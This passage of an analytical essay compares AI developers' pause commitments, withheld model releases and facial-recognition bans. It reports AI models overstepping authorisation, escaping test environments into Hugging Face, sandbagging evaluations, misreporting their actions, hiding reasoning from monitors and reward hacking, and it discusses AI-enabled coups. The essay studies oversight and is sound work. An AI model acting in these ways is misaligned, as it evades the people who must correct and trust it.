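Giving each reviewer a veto makes refusal much easier than a majority vote would. Suppose three reviewers each recognise a dangerous run half the time, independently. At least one of them would stop it 87.5 percent of the time, while a majority would stop it only 50 percent of the time. Vetoes also cause more mistaken refusals. If each reviewer wrongly objects to one safe run in ten, vetoes would block 27 percent of safe runs and a majority vote about 3 percent. These extra refusals are probably worth accepting for a run that could do severe and irreversible damage.

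In practice the reviewers will not be independent, because they work for the same company, read the same documents and see the same competitors catching up. Two of the three positions are in research, and a veto would delay the work of the people who hold them. OpenAI opens the safety cases to internal oversight bodies and auditors, but according to 卜's account, only the senior leaders have a veto. The colleague who writes the dissent report can make approval embarrassing but can't prevent it.

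Some critics of the safety-case approach want companies to slow down sooner. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) criticises a version in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and must halt development if it fails to do so. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake only at the edge, since the brakes may work more slowly than expected. Westover also argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would then have to rely on loose judgement under heavy pressure to approve, and companies could continue as before with the auditors' approval.

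OpenAI's guidelines require a case before and during training, so the first objection applies less to them. The second objection applies more, because the company's own executives judge the case. Westover's premise could equally support a firm refusal, since a builder who can't make the case hasn't met the burden of proof. Such a refusal depends on the reviewers being willing to veto a run that the company has spent months preparing.

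### Google DeepMind, Meta and the EU Code of Practice

Other companies' halt clauses differ mainly in how much choice they leave the company. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, a model that reaches an "alert threshold" needs a response plan. If the available safeguards might not be enough, the plan "may" put deployment or further development on hold, which leaves the decision to the company. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) lists internal bodies that could approve the plan, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council.

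Meta's February 2025 framework is blunter. Meta stops development if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the catastrophic scenarios the framework lists and Meta cannot reduce that risk. At a lower level of risk, Meta does not release the model until it has reduced the risk. The word "uniquely" is the weak point, because the clause might not apply if a rival's model already makes the same attack possible. A careless competitor could therefore weaken Meta's duty to stop, much as it can remove Anthropic's.

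The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to develop, release or use a model only if its systemic risks (risks on the scale of a whole society) are acceptable. If they are not, the company must reduce them first, and may have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This requirement to stop is broader than any in the companies' own frameworks. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it can set a limit its models are likely to stay within. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

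| Framework | What triggers a halt | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | A threshold reached without the required safeguards | The safeguards, or use of the exception for rivals |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | A "highly capable" model, if Anthropic is clearly ahead or all its close rivals are careful | A strong safety argument, parity with careful rivals, or loss of the lead |
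| OpenAI | A "Critical" capability the company cannot rule out | Safeguards the company considers adequate |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | An alert threshold reached without adequate safeguards, if the company so decides | Adequate safeguards |
| Meta, 2025 | A model that uniquely enables a catastrophe, with no way to reduce the risk | A way to reduce the risk |
| EU Code of Practice | A risk that fails the company's own criteria | A risk that meets them |

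Anthropic dropped its own pause commitment, but it still has some obligation to stop because it signed the Code. Anthropic and OpenAI each cover their legal duties in a separate compliance document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers both the EU's and California's laws on advanced AI, applies to models the company has released and only in some cases to models it uses internally. A company's best-known safety policy therefore may not contain the promises that a regulator can enforce, and those promises may barely cover training.

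### Shared limits and the dispute over perplexity

Companies that won't stop alone could agree on where to stop. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit.

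*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman as writing that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. That is closer to a permanent ban than anything in the frameworks. They also argued that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. On that view, making a model behave well is not enough to justify building it. But the proposed limits would loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable, so in practice they would delay superintelligence rather than rule it out.

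The limits need a measure that rival companies can share. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity earlier in November, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. A language model starts its training by learning to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge amount of text. Perplexity measures how well it does this. If the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then:

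Perplexity = (1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Suppose the probabilities for three tokens were 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. They multiply to 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. The model did as well as someone choosing at random among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which ranks models in the same order.

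Under Pachocki's proposal, each company would commit not to cross a common limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI reached a particular milestone. A company would know during the first stage of training that it was approaching the limit, before anyone had used the finished model, so it could stop earlier than most capability tests allow. Once everyone agreed how to measure the limit, the result would also be hard to dispute, unlike Anthropic's judgement about whether a model could replace its researchers.

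In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. A commentator from METR quoted there was unsure that it was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than counting computing power. Companies keep finding ways to train better models with the same computing power, so a limit on computing power alone would let models grow steadily more capable, while perplexity would register the improvement.

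On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer replied with the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage of training. But Kaplan warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit and a complete scheme would need to make up for them.

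Kaplan notes that perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns to solve science problems and write code. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in what they can do. A company that reached the limit could stop the first stage of training, put the rest of its computing power into reinforcement learning, and produce a much more dangerous model without breaking the agreement. It would also be doing more of the kind of training that OpenAI paused in August.

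The figures could mislead because perplexity depends partly on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models give the same sentence the same overall probability, 1 in 4,096. A model that divides the sentence into four tokens has a perplexity of 8, while one that divides it into six has a perplexity of 4. To make their scores comparable, companies would have to measure per character instead of per token, and use the same text. The text would have to stay secret, or a company could change its training data to get the score it wanted.

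Someone outside the companies would also have to check the results. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give independent evaluators about as much access as its own risk-assessment teams have. Evaluators with that access could measure perplexity themselves and test the model again after reinforcement learning, against a separate limit. Pachocki's proposal allows for this because it would base the common limits on loss "and other measurements".

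## Staged and withheld model releases

After training a model, a company can stage its release, making it available to more users or in stronger versions as evidence accumulates, or it can withhold the model from general release. Companies have done both since 2019, mostly because they feared misuse. In the best-known cases, the public soon got much the same ability anyway, in another version or from another company.

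### GPT-2

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nearly nine months: 124 million parameters in February 2019, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. It feared that people would use the largest model to write fake news, impersonate others online or produce spam in bulk. In February it had little evidence for these fears beyond the quality of the model's text, since nobody outside OpenAI had had a chance to misuse it.

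Before releasing a larger version of GPT-2, OpenAI considered how easily people could produce coherent text with it, how soon others would copy it, and whether anyone was misusing the versions already out. Outside researchers helped with this assessment. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of the model's text at 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95 percent of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it released the full model.

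One of OpenAI's reasons for releasing the full GPT-2 model was that its output was only slightly more credible than that of the version already available. Its credibility score was 0.19 points higher than that version's, but 0.84 points higher than the May version's, so a comparison with the May version would have been less reassuring. OpenAI never said what score, or how many cases of misuse, would have made it withhold the full model.

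By then, withholding the model was achieving little, because two recent Brown University graduates had published their own full-size copy in August. They estimated that reproducing it would cost about $50,000 in computing.

People now often tell the GPT-2 story as a joke about excessive caution. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, recalls that OpenAI held back an early GPT model as too dangerous and then unveiled ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at the company who had worked on the release, objected that although releasing everything at once would probably have been fine, it was not the responsible choice given what people knew in February 2019. Brundage has the better argument, because a delay of a few months did little harm and OpenAI could not yet estimate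 the risk. The lack of visible misuse in 2019 is weak evidence either way, since nobody knows how much misuse the delay prevented.

### Voice Engine and VALL-E 2

OpenAI's Voice Engine can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. The company announced it in March 2024 but gave it only to a small group of partners, who tried it for uses such as reading to children and restoring the speech of a patient who had lost it. Partners had to get the speaker's consent and tell listeners the voice was artificial. OpenAI worried about impersonation in a year with many elections and advised banks to stop using voices to identify customers. It said small tests and public debate would inform its decision about a wider release but did not say what findings would justify one.

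In June 2024 Microsoft researchers reported that VALL-E 2, a model that can imitate a voice from about three seconds of speech, had matched human recordings in naturalness and similarity to the speaker on two standard test collections. They described the model as purely a research project and said they had no plans to put it in a product or give the public more access.

Neither model seems to have been generally released since. But OpenAI was already using Voice Engine for ChatGPT's preset voices, and by the end of 2025 it was letting approved business customers create custom voices with the speaker's recorded consent. Microsoft offers approved customers a similar service. In August 2025 Microsoft published another speech model, VibeVoice, for anyone to download. It removed the code within weeks because people were using it in unintended ways, but anyone who had already copied it could keep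 using it.

Other companies sold voice cloning while OpenAI and Microsoft held theirs back. In March 2025 the product-testing organisation Consumer Reports found that four of six such products had no meaningful safeguard against cloning someone's voice without consent. Holding back therefore did little to stop fraudsters from faking the voice of a victim's relative.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. The news site NCT put the number of partners at more than 40. According to NCT's account of the model's 244-page system card, the developer's report on test results and safeguards, early versions had escaped from secured test environments and deliberately scored low on evaluations.

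The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure that Mythos was much better in practice at finding them.

On 9 June, nine weeks after the restricted launch, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards send some requests to a weaker model. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with this release.

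A restricted release gives defenders time to repair serious flaws before attackers get an equally good tool. Its value depends on how many they repair in that time, so a count of repairs made by June would be the best measure of whether this one worked. The restriction also depends on every partner keeping outsiders from using the model. If each of 40 organisations had a 1 percent chance of letting an outsider use it, there would be a 33 percent chance that at least one did.

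### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows that a company can confirm a model is dangerous and release it within days. When OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra in August 2026, it said it would eventually release the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), so it was treating the pause as a delay from the start.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the Critical threshold for hacking, the first model the company had rated that high. Astra had scored 100 percent on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. Because the model might have learned those answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. With experts guiding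 the assessment, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

OpenAI's case for release rested on its safeguards. In tests designed to trick models into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 percent. At Astra's rate, someone who made ten independent attempts would still have about a 59 percent chance of getting at least one past the model. OpenAI relies on separate filters and account monitoring to catch the requests that Astra doesn't refuse.

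OpenAI had begun releasing the model by 4 September. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations had access first and that paying ChatGPT users would follow within days. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It also disclosed that it had restarted its large training run, which had been paused, on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place.

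Governments sometimes influence when companies make a model available and to whom. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a few partners at the US government's request, and Anthropic had to withdraw two models for part of June under a government order.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), people expected a major improvement, especially in handling tasks without human help. But on 28 September, OpenAI said it was holding the model back.

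Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other whether it reported its own actions accurately. Kobie adds that it did not tell people about some things it had done or failed to do. These faults are worse together, because a user who gets a false report may never find out that the model overstepped.

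Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement that GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent and "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Jain described a trade-off between a model that gives up whenever it meets an obstacle and one that pushes past every obstacle and may do things nobody allowed. OpenAI does not seem to have published the scores or said where the bar was. Outsiders therefore know that the company was willing to give up a planned release, but not whether the model narrowly missed a preset limit or was so bad that any limit would have stopped it.

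Several researchers quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said that such decisions should not depend only on a company's voluntary process, and warned that training a model to do better on the test that exposed a problem does not necessarily fix the problem. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but acknowledged that the published information did not show how likely it was to cause harm. Baronchelli's research suggests that tests of a single AI agent can miss what happens when many agents interact.

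News reports disagreed about whether OpenAI had cancelled the model or delayed it. OpenAI gave up on the release, but *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception* (Davis, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the company would investigate the failures, strengthen its monitoring and use the same base model for further research. The base model is the product of the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. OpenAI did not reject the whole 6.1 series, since its *Deployment safety* page lists a safety document for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra.

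### What changed in GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after it shelved GPT-6.1. In Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, OpenAI's summary of the safety results compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra, not with the version it had withheld. Both can be set against that common predecessor:

| | GPT-6.1 Astra (withheld) | GPT-6.2 Astra (released) |
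|---|---|---|
| Staying within its authorisation | Worse than GPT-6 Astra | Similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests |
| Reporting its own work | Worse than GPT-6 Astra | More likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles |
| Recognising tests | No public result | More signs of it than GPT-6 Astra |
| Evading monitors that read its reasoning | No public result | Better at it than GPT-6 Astra in some tests |

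OpenAI seems to have largely corrected the tendency to exceed authorisation. The problem with honest reporting partly remained, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". Failing to mention an obstacle may be much less serious than giving a false account of what the model did, which could justify releasing one version and not the other. Outsiders can't judge how much better the replacement is without GPT-6.1's scores on the same tests.

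The last two rows also make the "similar" result less reassuring. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become more misleading and the challenge grows with each model. GPT-6 Astra is a questionable standard for comparison, since OpenAI called it its most aligned model to date but Mowshowitz considered it "pretty misaligned".

Outside testers did change GPT-6.2 before its release. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, got access on 26 October. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test in which an early variant, with the separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. With the full safeguards on, every variant had refused throughout. SecureBio delivered its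 final report on 13 November, four days before the launch. Those four days were enough for OpenAI to act on a fault it had already been working on, but too few to deal with a new one without delaying the release. SecureBio's assessment covered biological misuse, so it did not check for the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1.

### Refusing a version or refusing an ability

OpenAI rejected one version of Astra but did not rule out models that can carry out long tasks independently. A "not in this form" verdict made sense because a persistent model that respects its limits would be useful, and the company had some reason to think it could build one. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic was more worried about the ability itself, but it released a model of the same class once it had safeguards. OpenAI did the same with GPT-6 Astra.

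To rule out an ability, a company would have to say it will not release any model that has it, whatever the safeguards. OpenAI has moved away from fixed limits on release. According to Fortune (2025), it once said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk", but its April 2025 framework replaced that promise with the exception for rivals' releases, which could cover even "critical risk". OpenAI did not need that exception for GPT-6 Astra because it judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough.

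This approach is reasonable for hacking ability, since the same skills help defenders repair software. It works less well for an ability that has few good uses or that no safeguard can reliably control.

### The risks that remain

Withholding a model from the public removes only some of its risks:

| Decision | Misuse by outsiders | Theft of the model | Harm from the model's own actions |
|---|---|---|---|
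| Release to all | Possible | Possible | Possible anywhere people use it |
| Release to a few | Less likely | Possible | Possible at the company and its partners |
| Use internally only | Unlikely without a leak or theft | Possible | Possible, including outside if the model escapes |
| Keep unused | None unless someone steals it | Possible | None while nobody runs it |
| Do not train | None | None | None |

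In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, according to Axios. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that an unreleased model was involved. The attack happened during a hacking test, so withholding the model from the public would not have prevented it.

OpenAI later simulated the same situation with tasks hard enough that a model might try to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56 percent of the tests, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Astra may have recognised that it was being tested, since Mowshowitz considers it highly aware of evaluations. The tests ran without the production safeguards, so the 56 percent does not measure how GPT-5.6 Sol behaves in normal use.

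OpenAI has acknowledged that it considered the reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models its highest-risk work. According to its safety overview, GPT-6 Astra had to go through an alignment evaluation that could block internal use before staff could use the model. Blocking a model at this stage is better than blocking it at launch, because staff may use it for weeks or months before customers do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, each with its own protections. But the company does not appear to have said whether its staff stopped using GPT-6.1 Astra when it cancelled the release.

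Theft of a model's weights, its learned parameters, is a different danger because nobody can reverse it. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the company's filters or monitoring. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its model LLaMA, and about a week later someone posted them on the forum 4chan. OpenAI responded to Astra's hacking abilities with stronger encryption and protection of its weights, among other measures. These steps lower the risk of theft, but only deleting every copy of the weights, or never training the model, would remove it.

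Competitors can make a withheld release irrelevant by building a similar model themselves, as the Brown graduates did with GPT-2. About five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, OpenAI began releasing a model whose hacking abilities it rated Critical. Delay can still be worthwhile, but it achieves much less unless people use the time to repair software or change how banks identify customers.

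### Employees who would never release some models

Some people at Anthropic and OpenAI now want to go further than delaying releases. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. According to its sources, both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. Some insiders think better techniques will solve the problem, while others doubt it and want the companies to stop training new models entirely.

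The sources told Mills that the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. They gave two main reasons. Under reinforcement learning, more capable models get better at cheating to earn rewards, including by bypassing safeguards. Researchers had also relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad intentions, but the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the monitors. One researcher said that models smarter than people would be able to trick them, and that many existing safety methods would then stop working.

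Several employees also feared that executives would put profits before safety. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work.

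Mills' sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter, so the article can't show what share of employees hold these views. But the concern about hidden reasoning matches what OpenAI reported about GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic also concedes in its reply the main weakness of internal-only use. Keeping a model inside the company helps a great deal if the danger is misuse by customers, but if the model deceives the people supervising it, its developers are exposed first. The employees who would stop training have the more consistent answer to that danger, although a company that stopped alone would still face less careful rivals.

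### The case against keeping models internal

Some of the insiders Mills describes want the most advanced AI to stay inside the top companies, which would give outsiders access through products for business, science and mathematics. One objection is that this would give a few firms abilities nobody else had. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of problems. Other mathematicians can check the proofs, but they can't ask the models their own questions.

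The same advantage in business, hacking or politics would be more worrying. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that a small group with exclusive access to very capable AI could use it to seize power, because it would no longer need the cooperation of many other people. They recommend sharing capabilities among several parties to prevent this. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research warn that a company could use its internal models to build better ones and pull far ahead before governments or the public noticed. Both scenarios are hypothetical, but a public release would reduce the danger they describe.

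Outsiders also learn less about a model they can't use. Part of METR's evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research dates from after the model's release. The public got little more than a statement to journalists about GPT-6.1 Astra, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra came with a full system card. However, a company can publish test results without releasing the model. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview but published a long system card for it.

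If the danger is misuse, a company can reduce the concentration of power without a general release by giving independent evaluators and public researchers supervised access, and it could also let them publish their findings. If the danger is that the model deceives its supervisors, giving more people access would spread the risk, and the company should stop its own staff from using the model too. Its executives would then gain no exclusive power from the model, though they would still have to protect or delete the weights.

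## Bans and moratoria on facial recognition

A legislature or regulator can stop everyone under its authority from using a technology, whereas a company that withholds a model binds only itself. Several legislatures and regulators have restricted facial recognition in this way. The software converts a photograph of a face into a list of numbers and scores how closely they match those from another photograph. When someone unlocks a phone, the software compares their face with one stored image. Detectives use it to search a database of named people for a match to a picture of an unknown suspect. In live scanning, cameras check everyone who walks past against a watchlist of people the police or a shop want to find. Most bans apply to police searches, live scanning or both.

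### Two arguments for a ban

One argument for banning facial recognition is that it makes too many mistakes, or makes more of them about some groups than others. The other is that it lets the authorities track people through public places, which would be wrong even if the software never made a mistake. Campaigners often use both arguments, but more accurate software would address only the first.

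Facial recognition software has become much better. In *Face Recognition*, a talk on NIST's tests of the software, Grother (2026) describes adding a 2004 portrait to a database of 12 million other people. Ten algorithms could find the portrait when given photographs of the same person taken up to 17 years later, including one in full profile. Grother thinks a leading recent algorithm will always find a person who is in the database, provided the stored photograph is not too old and the image is unmanipulated and of reasonable quality. Identical twins still cause problems, as do very small or blurred faces, which street cameras often produce.

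The errors are also still unequal. In a false positive, the software matches two different people. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that the rate of these errors varies by age, sex and race even with excellent images, mainly because some faces resemble each other more than others do. In one search test that Grother presents, an algorithm falsely matched about 1 in 16 East Asian women and about 1 in 1,300 East European men. Some algorithms are much less unequal than others, so a careful buyer can avoid the worst. An objection based on errors is therefore usually a reason to wait or to use a different algorithm.

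The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) campaigns against live face recognition, and Stanley (2026) sets out its surveillance argument in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*. With a network of cameras, the police can receive an alert when someone appears, find every recording of that person, reconstruct their movements and work out whom they meet. This all works better with more accurate software, so technical progress makes the objection stronger. Supporters can reply that a system that immediately deletes every unmatched face can't reconstruct anyone's past movements. Deletion does protect people as long as the operator keeps to it, but the police would still be checking the identity of everyone who passes.

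### The arithmetic of live scanning

Suppose cameras scan 100,000 faces, 10 of them belong to people on the watchlist, and the software recognises 9 of those 10. The table shows how many of its alerts are right at different false-alert rates, meaning the share of other passers-by it wrongly flags:

| False-alert rate | False alerts | Correct alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
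| 0.1% | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| 0.0003% | 0.3 | 9 | 97% |

At the highest rate, the software correctly raises no alert for 99.9 percent of the people who are not on the list, but 11 of every 12 alerts still send an officer to the wrong person because nearly everyone who walks past is not on the list. Recognising all 10 wanted people instead of 9 would raise the share of correct alerts only from 8 to 9 percent.

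The false-alert rate also depends on the length of the watchlist, because the software compares each passer-by with every name on it. For small rates, Grother gives the approximation:

False-alert rate = number of people on the watchlist × false-match rate for a single comparison

In Grother's example, a casino has a list of 500 known cheats and software that wrongly matches one pair of faces in a million. Each innocent visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of triggering an alert, so 10,000 visitors a day produce five false alerts. With 10,000 names on the list, the same software would produce about 100. Some algorithms don't follow this pattern. An operator can always reduce false alerts by requiring a closer match, but the software will then miss more of the people on the list.

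### What British police report

London's Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests using live facial recognition between September 2024 and September 2025, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that the force scanned more than three million faces and had about ten false alerts, a rate of 0.0003 percent. If each arrest came from a separate correct alert, at least 99 percent of the alerts were correct.

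The British Transport Police had a similar false-alert rate but a much worse result. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) says that the force scanned over 330,000 faces and got one false alert, a rate of about 0.0003 percent, and no correct ones. A low false-alert rate therefore doesn't show that a deployment is useful, because usefulness depends on how many wanted people walk past.

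Sussex police reported 61 alerts from 180,000 faces, all correct, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. Scanning that many faces without a false alert rules out a false-alert rate above about 0.002 percent, but it doesn't show that the software is perfect. The forces compiled these figures themselves, and an alert count can't include people on the watchlist whom the cameras missed.

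The case against the Metropolitan Police is therefore weak on total errors but stronger on unequal errors, since eight of the ten false alerts were of Black people. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether the imbalance is significant depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more Black people among ten false alerts about 5.5 percent of the time. If a quarter were, it would do so about 0.04 percent of the time. The make-up of the watchlist also matters, because people are most often confused with others of the same sex and background. If most people on the list are Black, Black passers-by will get more false alerts even from an algorithm that is equally accurate for every group.

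Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group, opposes scanning three million people whatever the error rate. It called live facial recognition a mass surveillance tool that risks making London feel like "an open prison".

### New York's schools

The clearest example of an evaluation of facial recognition that ended in refusal is in New York State. In 2018 Lockport High School, in western New York, began installing facial recognition cameras. In December 2020 the state barred all public and private schools from buying or using nearly all biometric technology, which identifies people by their bodies. The exceptions were fingerprint checks on job applicants and the identification of staff who had agreed in writing.

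The law made the ban depend on a study by the state's Office of Information Technology Services, which had to report on whether and when such technology was appropriate in schools. The study had to cover twelve topics, including privacy and civil rights. The ban would last until 1 July 2022 or until the state's education commissioner authorised the technology, whichever came later.

The office published its report on 7 August 2023, more than a year after the earliest date the ban could have ended. If the law had expired on that date, schools could have switched their cameras on before the office finished the study. According to Newsday's *New York bans facial recognition in schools* (2023), the report concluded that the risks to students' privacy and civil rights outweighed the potential security benefits. Wallace, a state legislator who supported the ban, adds in the statement *Education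 Commissioner Right to Ban Facial Recognition Technology in Schools* that the technology was expensive and unproven.

On 27 September 2023, New York State's education commissioner, Betty Rosa, banned facial recognition in schools. She cited studies that found potentially higher false positive rates for children, women, people of colour, older people, and transgender and nonbinary people (New York State Education Department, 2023). She was also concerned that schools could use the technology without parents' consent. Against these risks, there was little information about real situations in which the technology had detected a violent incident and helped to prevent it. Schools that had bought the technology with money from a state bond programme had to stop using it and certify that they had done so.

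The case meets most of the five conditions for being able to refuse:

| Condition | New York's schools |
|---|---|
| Evaluation before commitment | Partly. Most schools had not bought facial recognition, but Lockport had |
| Comparison with no system | Yes, though the order does not compare cameras with other security measures |
| A result that means "no", stated in advance | Only as a default. Without the commissioner's approval, the ban continued |
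| Someone with the power to act | Yes, the commissioner |
| A refusal that lasts | Yes, until the commissioner issues a new order |

The main weakness is that the law listed topics to study but no finding that would require a ban, so another commissioner could have read the same report and approved the cameras. The outcome depended mostly on the default, which put the burden of proof on those who wanted the technology. Rosa's order also sets no test for reopening the question. Since it relies on what was known "at this time", good evidence that the cameras prevent violence would be an obvious reason to reconsider, but better accuracy alone would not resolve the concerns about consent and surveillance.

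The pause also disrupted schools that already used biometrics. Campus Security Today's *New York Lifts Ban on Biometric Technologies in K-12 Schools* (2023) reports that more than 40 districts had been using them before the ban, for purposes such as paying for meals and checking in on school transport. The New York School Boards Association had objected to the law, according to the Security Industry Association's *New York Lifts Ban on Biometric Technologies in K-12 Schools* (2023). Rosa's order let schools decide about biometrics other than facial recognition after considering privacy, civil rights, effectiveness and parents' views. This shows that the evaluation could lead to approval as well as refusal, but a law limited to facial recognition would have spared those schools nearly three years of disruption.

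### San Francisco and the technology companies

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large US city to ban its own agencies, including the police, from using facial recognition. No study of a particular system preceded the ban. The city's legislators judged that the danger to civil rights substantially outweighed the claimed benefits, citing both racial injustice and continuous government monitoring. The ban also covered information that others had obtained with the technology. Later that year, the legislators had to amend it so that city staff could keep phones that unlock with a face.

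In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large companies limited their own sales. They chose very different conditions for ending the limits:

- **IBM** told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition, and set no condition for returning.
- **Amazon** stopped US police from using its face-matching service, Rekognition, for one year. In 2021 it extended the pause "until further notice".
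- **Microsoft** said it would not sell the technology to US police until a federal law governed its use.

Congress has not passed such a law, so Microsoft's condition remains unmet. In 2024 the company also barred US police from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition. IBM's and Amazon's commitments were narrower than they first sounded. In 2023 IBM won a contract for a British government biometrics system that includes face matching. IBM said this was consistent with its promise because the system was not for mass surveillance. In January 2024 a US Justice Department inventory listed an FBI project using Rekognition, and Amazon denied that this broke its pause.

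None of the three seems to have openly resumed selling face matching to US police. But specialist suppliers never stopped, so these decisions did little to limit what the police could buy.

### Axon's ethics board

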